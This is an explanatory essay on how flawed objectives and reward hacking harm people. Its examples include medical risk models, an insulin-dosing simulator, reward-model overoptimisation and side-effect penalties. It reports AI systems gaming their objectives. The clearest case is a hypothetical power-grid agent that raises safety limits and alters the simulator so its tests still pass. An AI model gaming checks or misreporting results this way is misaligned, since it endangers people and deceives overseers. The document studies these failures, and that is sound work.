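Caruana and colleagues (2015) reported on a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the asthmatics in its data had received intensive care. This correctly described the records, but a hospital deciding whom it can safely send home needs to know the risk for patients who don't receive intensive care.

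An invented example shows how this could kill patients. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die on an ordinary ward. A model that perfectly predicted the recorded deaths would give asthmatics a risk of 5% and rank them as the safest group. A hospital that sent the safest group home would raise their risk from 5% to 20%. Even perfect learning from unlimited records of the same kind would not remove the error, so it lies in the objective. The finding shows only that deaths were possible, because a model's predictions can't harm patients until a hospital acts on them.

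Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that used health care costs to estimate medical need. Cost understates need when people get too little treatment. Suppose two people are equally sick, but one visits a clinic every month and costs 10,000 dollars a year, while the other lives too far away to go often and costs 4,000. A program that ranks patients by cost would offer extra help to the first person, who already gets more care. Even a ranking that is perfectly accurate about cost can pass over people whose illnesses have gone untreated.

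Laidlaw and colleagues cite the Obermeyer study among examples of real-world harm from reward hacking. That label is rather loose for a program that only predicts costs, because such a program can defeat the purpose of its objective without a strategy. Ranking patients by cost could cause deaths, and it would be reasonable to infer that it has if extra care prevents deaths and the ranking keeps very sick people from getting it. To show this, researchers would have to compare deaths among patients the ranking excluded from extra care with deaths among equally sick patients it selected.

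### Who gets the liver

People dispute how the UK's score for offering donated livers treats younger patients. An examiner can ask the same questions about this score, because a formula can have a faulty objective whether or not a machine learned it.

The number of years such a score counts can change how it ranks patients of different ages. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a 25-year-old would live 4 more years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 36 extra years and the older patient 11. If the score counts only the first five years, these gains shrink to 1 year and 4 years, and the older patient goes first. The calculation is correct for those five years, but the score is wrong to leave out the years after them.

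A short horizon may be justified, however. In this example, the younger patient can probably wait for another liver and the older one can't, so giving the first liver to the older patient might save both. Predictions of survival over 40 years are also much less reliable than predictions over five. Whether the horizon is a mistake therefore depends on how many livers will become available, and on whether people want the score to save the most lives or the most years of life.

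Deaths are also harder to attribute to such a score than to the dispatcher's. When there are fewer livers than patients, some patients will die under any ranking. If a younger patient dies after a suitable liver was offered to someone ranked higher, we can infer that the ranking affected who died. Showing that it increased the number of deaths would require comparing deaths across the whole waiting list under two different rankings.

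### Insulin and the price of treatment

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison in the diabetes simulator by training one policy on the proxy and another on the true reward, then measuring the same health risk for both.

The simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a glucose monitor. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Their base policy imitated a conventional automatic controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The proxy correlated with the true reward under this base policy, so it met their definition of a reasonable proxy.

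They trained each kind of policy five times with different random seeds and reported the median true reward. All the values are negative, and a value closer to zero means a healthier patient.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost-based proxy | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual glucose histories and doses | −47.6 |
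| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the simulated patient's health risk score about eight times as bad as under the base policy. The five runs varied very little, so one bad run doesn't explain the result. The experiment didn't measure deaths, and a score eight times as bad needn't mean eight times the chance of dying. But real patients could die of glucose levels far outside the healthy range, so a similar failure in real treatment could be fatal.

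The two penalties help explain how the harm came about. A policy can give doses slightly smaller than the base policy's because insulin costs money. Over many doses the reductions add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual doses therefore failed to improve on the base policy, whereas penalizing unusual combinations of dose and glucose history nearly matched training on the true reward. (Each figure is for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which would have been harder to find without a true health score.) A doctor who reviewed the doses one at a time might well approve nearly all of them, so an examiner should also look at the glucose levels that a policy produces over days.

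Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to correct the objective itself. Their proxy counted hospital bills as well as insulin, but it still led to a policy that sacrificed the patient's health for lower costs. Adding a bill for the consequences makes a cost measure safe only if the bill is large enough and covers the harms that matter.

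Their method compares complete simulated treatments, each 5,760 steps or 20 days long, from the current policy and a reference policy. A judge picks the better treatment in each pair, and the program learns a correction to add to the proxy. It then trains a new policy on the corrected objective and repeats the process. The repaired objective produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four test environments, including the insulin one. But when they trained a new insulin policy on the repaired objective for much longer than during the repair, its performance eventually deteriorated. The judge was also simulated, using the true health score. Real doctors would be slower, would disagree with one another, and might miss a harm that takes more than 20 days to appear.

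### The case for using proxies anyway

Despite these cases, using a proxy can still be reasonable where lives are at stake. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a perfect objective is impossible to write in many domains. A self-driving car's objective, for instance, would have to correctly weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else. A flawed proxy can also contain a lot of information about what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generally needed fewer comparisons to repair one than to learn an objective from scratch. In a small test world where a robot waters tomatoes, their method did not recover near-optimal behaviour when it started from a random objective.

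The better defence of a proxy is that the human judgement it replaces is also a flawed measure. A doctor who estimates need by talking to patients may underestimate it in people who complain little, and never meets those who don't come to the clinic. In Copenhagen, human dispatchers missed more cardiac arrests than the classifier did. Rejecting a system because its objective is imperfect leaves the existing errors in place, and some of those also kill people. In his literature review, Tuovinen describes a paper with the related argument that preventable deaths may result if developers delay a medical system that works well for most patients because it performs poorly for minority groups.

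This defence is sound as far as it goes, so the examiner should also compare the policy with achievable alternatives. If the human dispatchers in the invented city had been doing badly, with 3.10 expected deaths per 100 calls, the policy that keeps all ambulances in the city would be an improvement, at 2.89. With the human dispatchers as the base policy, it wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the service would still have 0.65 more expected deaths per 100 calls than necessary, because spreading the ambulances out would reduce the figure to 2.24.

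The average would also hide who bears the risk. Under the city policy, an urban caller has a 2.1% chance of dying and a rural caller a 10% chance. A service that cites the overall figure to defend its proxy should have to publish both rates too. The argument from delay has the same weakness, since "works well for most patients" has to mean that those patients are healthier, and a good proxy score can't establish that.

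Human errors also vary between doctors or dispatchers, so a colleague may catch some of them, whereas a formula repeats the same error wherever a service uses it. A comparison made on past cases can become outdated once a system starts to maximize the measure, because measures tend to become less reliable when they become targets (Goodhart's law).

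## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed objective

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to control something. Goodhart's law is better known as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Taken literally, this is too strong, because plenty of measures stay useful as targets, and a lot depends on how strongly they are optimised. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which makes it especially critical for AI.

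A clinic that uses a score to choose among three treatment plans runs little risk if competent doctors wrote all three, but a program that searches a million plans for the highest score may find a deadly one that no doctor would have written.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises each in one line. The medical examples here are invented.

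In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure contains noise, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the largest errors. Suppose a triage score equals a patient's true severity $X$ plus an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

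$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=x]-\mathbb{E}[X]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\bigr).$$

If severity and error vary equally, a patient who scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points sicker than average. Patients with higher scores are still typically sicker, so this kind of noise can't explain why a system does worse when it optimises harder.

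In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Among diabetics whose blood sugar is too high, lower readings correlate with better health. A program that learned this from their records could keep lowering a patient's blood sugar until the patient died. The invented dispatcher has the same problem, because its records contained no very long waits. According to *Embedded Agency*, this variant is harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

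*Causal* Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with the goal but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Fever often accompanies a dangerous infection. If a ward's software is rewarded for normal temperatures, it can give every patient a drug that lowers fever but doesn't treat the infection.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people game the measure. For example, callers may learn that saying "not breathing" brings an ambulance sooner and start saying it for broken ankles. A patient in cardiac arrest then has to compete with them for an ambulance.

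El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, under which over-optimising a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, under which it damages the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If the tail is long, enormous errors are rare but common enough to matter. A search for the highest score will then tend to find them, because an enormous score is easier to reach through an enormous error than through an enormously good outcome.

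An imperfect measure can also be harmless however hard a system optimises it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the highest-scoring option is still the best. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward could improve throughout optimisation, decline at once, or decline and then improve, depending on conditions. So an examiner who finds an error in an objective still has to ask which actions the error favours.

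### Why the omitted things run down

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint function $C$ that also rises with every attribute. Only states $s$ with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then increases this objective step by step until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

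The paper's example is a system that recommends content, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital. Suppose the hospital has four attributes, which are speed of admission, number of operations, medication checks and infection control. Its total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The objective counts only the first two attributes.

| State of the hospital | Objective | Total value |
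|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 4 | 17.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises and then falls, but the fall can't be detected from the objective, which rises throughout. At the start, another small unit of speed takes away only about 0.3 units of medication checks, because the hospital has neglected speed and has checks to spare. At (5, 5, 5, 5), where total value peaks, a unit of speed takes away one unit of checks. By (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2) it takes away 3.4 units, and total value is back at 17.6, so beyond that point the hospital would have been better off without the system.

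Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If medication checks were still above their minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing them slightly and using the freed resources to admit patients faster, so it could not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state needn't be bad. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which it must be. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Technically, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually drives utility below a level that depends on that minimum, whichever incomplete objective it has and whatever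 algorithm it uses.

The condition about the minimum suggests a simple repair. If hospital rules prevented medication checks and infection control from falling below 4, the system would end at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a total value of 19.7. That is better than the start, even though the objective is just as incomplete as before. Any floor above 2 would leave the hospital better off. But someone has to know which attributes need a floor, and a designer who knew that might have included them in the objective.

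The theorem describes the eventual outcome but not how soon it occurs. A system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have done only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also examine a robot whose designer can replace the objective at regular intervals. They show that this can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At each interval, the objective should contain the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they use. In the hospital, speed and operations were the right attributes to include at first, and the system should stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), when all four matter equally. They also consider keeping the omitted attributes constant, which is the idea behind penalties on a system's impact.

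### The car that stopped merging

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of optimisation pressure by simulating their nine flawed objectives in four environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment, and an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. For each objective they trained policies on neural networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest. The larger networks generally scored better on the written objective. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly as the networks grew, because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

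In the clearest case, a policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The intended outcome was a short average commute, but the written objective was a high average speed. Policies with smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the people on the ramp stuck, and would have blocked an ambulance there too.

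The invented dispatcher could change in the same way. A modest search might find better places for ambulances to wait and raise the score from 76 to 78 without leaving anyone waiting very long. Expected deaths would fall from 2.24 to 2.22 per 100 calls. An engineer who extended this trend to a score of 81 would predict 2.19 deaths. But a more thorough search reaches 81 by moving every ambulance into the city, which raises expected deaths to 2.89.

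Finer control and longer training can add optimisation pressure, as larger networks do. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy control acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the score on the written objective stayed about the same, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem. In the river game, one objective had been harmless as the networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. It is therefore risky to call an objective safe after testing it against only one kind of pressure.

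The results are less alarming as evidence about deaths, because in two of the simulations the flawed objective was arguably better for patients. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier and kept intensive care use low, and the true reward fell because it included the political damage from the restrictions. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, and the true reward fell because the treatment was more expensive. The merging objective was the only one examined in which the proxy and true reward correlated negatively. In most other cases they correlated positively even when the true reward fell, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out the problem.

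Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation pressure on language models more precisely. When a language model is trained on human ratings, a second model, called a *reward model*, supplies the reward. Measuring the damage from over-optimising a reward model would require huge numbers of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then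 optimised a language model against each smaller model while checking how the gold standard scored the language model's answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured the distance $d$ that the policy had moved as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

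$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the error overtakes it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting value at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance. If the formulas hold that far, optimising a little past the peak loses some of the gain, and optimising to several times the peak distance makes the answers worse than they were before training.

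Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they later tested it with up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, they did not find that a larger model over-optimised more. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Perhaps this is because both could already write competent answers, whereas a larger network in a traffic simulator could discover a strategy that the smaller ones had missed. It is hard to tell from only two sizes of language model. The gold standard was itself a model, so a falling gold score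 means that the proxy and gold models score the answers differently, and people might not find the answers worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. Such training has a known bias towards long answers. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that fixing one visible symptom can leave the rest of the error in place.

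Updating the reward model helps for a while. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that predicted only an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps. Fresh feedback brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but in every round it was over-optimised again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but yields smaller gains each time. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better than simpler ones in validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a system optimises against them. Tests on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward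 model will withstand optimisation.

A recent experiment with a legal reasoning model shows how early the decline can start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports three measurements from the first tenth of a training run of 476 steps:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The test had only 84 questions, so the fall amounts to 14 answers. But a comparison on 320 questions before and after training also showed a decline, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon. Wrong answers to these legal test questions put no lives at risk, but a medical adviser that changed in the same way would sound more expert as it became less reliable.

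By step 45, the KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while barely increasing this measure, and they advised against using it to compare different optimisation methods.

### How much a safe objective has to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about people's preferences a designer must put into an objective to make it safe. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. The alternative is to judge actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But because the designer doesn't know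 the method, they can't check in advance what the system will do to get the reward.

In one example, an AI agent maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a protective device shuts equipment down because a sensor reading is too high. The agent raises the limits, which makes outages rarer, and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The agent scores very well, but the grid is now much more likely to suffer a catastrophic blackout, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a software change accepted.

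The company could patch the objective to rule out this strategy. The difficulty, according to Marklund and colleagues, is that there are too many possible strategies to list and exclude in advance. They turn this into a theorem. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the written one. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits that the written objective contains about the true one. If a fully capable system is to reach an expected true reward of at least $v$, then under their assumptions

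$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

The safety threshold is $v$. The reference value $q$ is the average true reward the same system would achieve by maximizing an objective unrelated to people's preferences, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

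The bracket grows with the information needed to specify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ enters because that outcome may be impossible, in which case the objective has to specify other safe outcomes until the system can achieve one. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the objective has to specify about a million outcomes on average.

With a threshold of 0.5, a reference of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is

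$$10^6\times\left[0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\right]\approx 10^6\times 2.33,$$

or about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues' gold standard supplied. On the other hand, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much more extreme numbers in mind. They suggest that a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the objective might need millions or billions of them.

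The bound is much more sensitive to $p$ than to the reference. Lowering the reference from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound less than fourfold, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable raises it a thousandfold. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that safe objectives are out of reach therefore has to justify a tiny value of $p$.

### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. Learning that leaving a patient for 40 minutes was terrible would not help the dispatcher judge a wait of 41 minutes. In real objectives, a short rule, such as a penalty for every further minute of waiting, sets the rewards for an enormous number of outcomes at once.

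Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a partial reply. They sort outcomes into groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The formula for the bound stays the same, but $p$ becomes the chance that the system can reach at least one outcome in a group. They suggest that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where a system can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, the chance of reaching the group equals the chance of reaching any single outcome in it, so the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

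This reply depends heavily on outcomes in a group being attainable together. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits. The truth probably lies between these extremes. There are many ways to get an ambulance to a patient within ten minutes, for example, and a blocked road rules out only some of them. The gap between 4 bits and 2.3 million bits is too wide for the theorem alone to settle much. The groups in this reply are also still independent of one another, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

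The theorem is about a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its objective. Developers usually stop training well before that point and then freeze the system. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it, and they leave open when it would be safe. So the theorem supports the claim that an objective fixed in advance would need an impractical amount of information if a system became capable enough and outcomes were hard enough to generalise across.

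### How bad counts as catastrophic

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revise their earlier definition of catastrophe, which compared a system with a very capable one that pursues an unrelated objective. They now consider this kind of definition problematic because it relies on assumptions about what the very capable system would do to the world. The inequality still follows from its premises, but it is less clear that falling below its threshold should be called catastrophic.

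The new definition uses two reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the system. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences and that a very short computer program could describe. In the game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player has built over years and continues to improve, and the orthogonal value might be that of a world filled with random blocks. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

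$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

So $\eta$ measures how much the system undoes of what people have built up. In a small grid world from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieved 3.9 or less would wipe out at least half of the benefit. The definition separates accidents from catastrophes because a robot that breaks a vase falls only a tiny fraction below the baseline. It also separates neglect from malice, because a system that deliberately did the worst it could would end far below the orthogonal value.

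Measured this way, the invented dispatcher is a minor failure. The baseline is the policy that spreads the ambulances out, with 2.24 expected deaths per 100 calls. As a rough stand-in for the orthogonal value, suppose that everyone waits very long and 10 callers die per 100 calls. The city policy, at 2.89 deaths, is about 8% of the way from the baseline to that value. (The true orthogonal value would be far worse, since a random arrangement of the world would contain no city.) The definition suits the question of whether a system might destroy a civilisation, but an examiner who used it to judge a dispatcher would treat preventable deaths as almost negligible.

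The later paper also notes that people need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. This fits poorly with the March theorem, which assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes a system can bring about. If the world already suits people in many ways, some good outcomes should be easier to reach than the theorem implies.

### Limiting the pressure

If a flawed objective helps at first and does harm later, one remedy is to stop optimising before the harm begins. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' law, in the March paper. Their system starts from the best policy available to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the true reward. It may move away from that policy only as far as the gain in its written objective, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, outweighs a penalty for the distance. A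 larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. If some of the equally good starting policies turn out better than others in the real environment, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some objective and some $\lambda$ with which the system does better than its starting point.

The law implies that such a setting exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Developers approximate it by stopping training early or by penalising a policy for moving away from a trusted one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the settings they used. The measure of distance also matters, as the two penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation showed.

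Limits that keep a system close to what people already do also mean that it will rarely discover a treatment nobody has thought of. They are worth having in an ambulance service, which mostly needs to avoid disasters, but less so in cancer research.

Knowing when to stop optimising is harder, because someone has to measure the true outcome while the score is still rising. Suppose the ambulance service tracked deaths. It would need about 9,300 calls under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.24 to 2.89 deaths per 100 calls at the usual 5% significance level. By then the city policy would have caused about 60 extra deaths. The rise in very long waits, from none to 10 per 100 calls, would show up much sooner, but only if someone had thought to count them.

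## Finding harm to things the objective leaves out

The hypothetical dispatcher's score left out very long waits, which harmed the patients the dispatcher was meant to serve. A system can also kill people who have nothing to do with its task.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the best route, the robot will probably knock it over, even if the detour is short, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might then short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the system may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task.

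A system with a narrow objective is indifferent to the things its objective leaves out, not hostile to them. A vase in the far corner of a room is safe from a robot that gains nothing by breaking it. The system endangers things that are in its way or that it can use up, which in an ambulance service include the crews.

Suppose the dispatcher can keep crews on duty after a 12-hour shift, and this gets an ambulance to one more patient in every 1,000 within 8 minutes. The score rises from 76.0% to 76.1%, and at the risks assumed earlier, this prevents 0.01 deaths per 1,000 calls. Suppose also that exhausted crews crash or give wrong doses often enough to cause 0.05 extra deaths per 1,000 calls. The long shifts then cause five times as many deaths as they prevent, but they still score higher, and would do so even if they caused 5 extra deaths instead of 0.05. A real crash would lower the score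 somewhat by taking an ambulance off the road, but the designers built the simulator from past calls and journey times, so its crews never get tired or crash.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) counts only effects that would still occur if the system followed the best possible policy for its reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) also includes harm caused by the system's ignorance. One of its cases is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in. Better perception would have prevented that but would not protect the dispatcher's crews, so the narrower definition is more useful to an examiner.

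### Searching for side effects

The search can start with a list of everyone and everything that shares the system's environment, whether or not the task concerns them. For the dispatcher, the list might begin like this:

| Who shares the environment | What the system could change | Can anyone undo it? | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance crews | Longer shifts, missed breaks | Tiredness yes, a crash no | Payroll records |
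| Other road users | More tired drivers at high speed | Not a death | Police crash reports |
| Patients with less urgent calls | Longer waits, as crews go elsewhere | Sometimes | Only in records of those calls |
| Neighbouring services | Fewer crews, if they lend some | Not a death | The neighbours' own records |

None of these changes appears in the dispatcher's own score. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are typically hard to identify at design time if they don't stop the system from finishing its task. The list also depends on where it is written. The trouble with the vacuum cleaner emerged only after the product reached Asia, and a list written in a country where few people sleep on the floor would probably have missed it.

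Next, the examiner compares what happens with the system to what happens without it. For example, the examiner can run a month of past calls through both the trained dispatcher and the rules it would replace, recording everything about the crews and vehicles rather than response times alone. The examiner should look at the longest shifts as well as the average, because if one crew in 30 works three hours too long, the average shift grows by only six minutes. A simulation can't reveal changes in anything it leaves out, which is a reason to introduce the system in a few districts first and compare crash reports and sick leave there with those in other districts.

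The comparison will turn up many harmless changes, so the examiner has to decide which to pursue. Saisubramanian and colleagues list seven properties of a side effect: how severe it is, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the system could avoid it, how often it happens, whether it happens every time the conditions for it arise, whether the system can observe it, and whether it prevents the system from completing its task. For lethal harm, reversibility should probably come first, because a manager can send an exhausted crew home but can't undo a fatal crash.

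Once someone has found a side effect, they can address it with a fixed limit, like the floors in the hospital example. The service can forbid shifts longer than 12 hours, regardless of the effect on the score. By contrast, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that reduces side effects only as far as it can without lowering task performance by more than a fixed amount. They say it doesn't suit safety-critical harm because it puts the task first.

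### Penalising change in general

A rule about shifts protects the crews but not whatever the examiner forgot to list. Researchers have therefore tried to write a penalty that covers side effects in general, without naming them. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the system receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

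where $r$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The *baseline* $s'$ is the state with which the system compares the actual one, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A system that has to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

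Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by what has become impossible. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the system can certainly get there and 0 if it can't (a discount can lower the value for states that take many steps to reach). *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all $N$ states $y$ of the world, with $s$ for the actual state and $s'$ for the baseline:

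$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(0,\;R(s';y)-R(s;y)\bigr).$$

Relative reachability penalizes a system for the share of possible states its actions put out of reach. A world containing only two vases has four states. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure, which checks only whether the system can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in either case, so it gives a system that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other. In a test world where an agent must push a box aside, relative reachability stopped the agent from getting the box permanently stuck in a corner, but the older measure did not.

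However, the measure does not fit deaths well. If the vases were people, each death would halve the number of reachable states, so the first would count as 0.5, the second as 0.25 and the tenth as about 0.001. A broken vase halves the number just as a death does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but someone would again have to specify what matters.

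Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the system a set of extra reward functions that have nothing to do with its task and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

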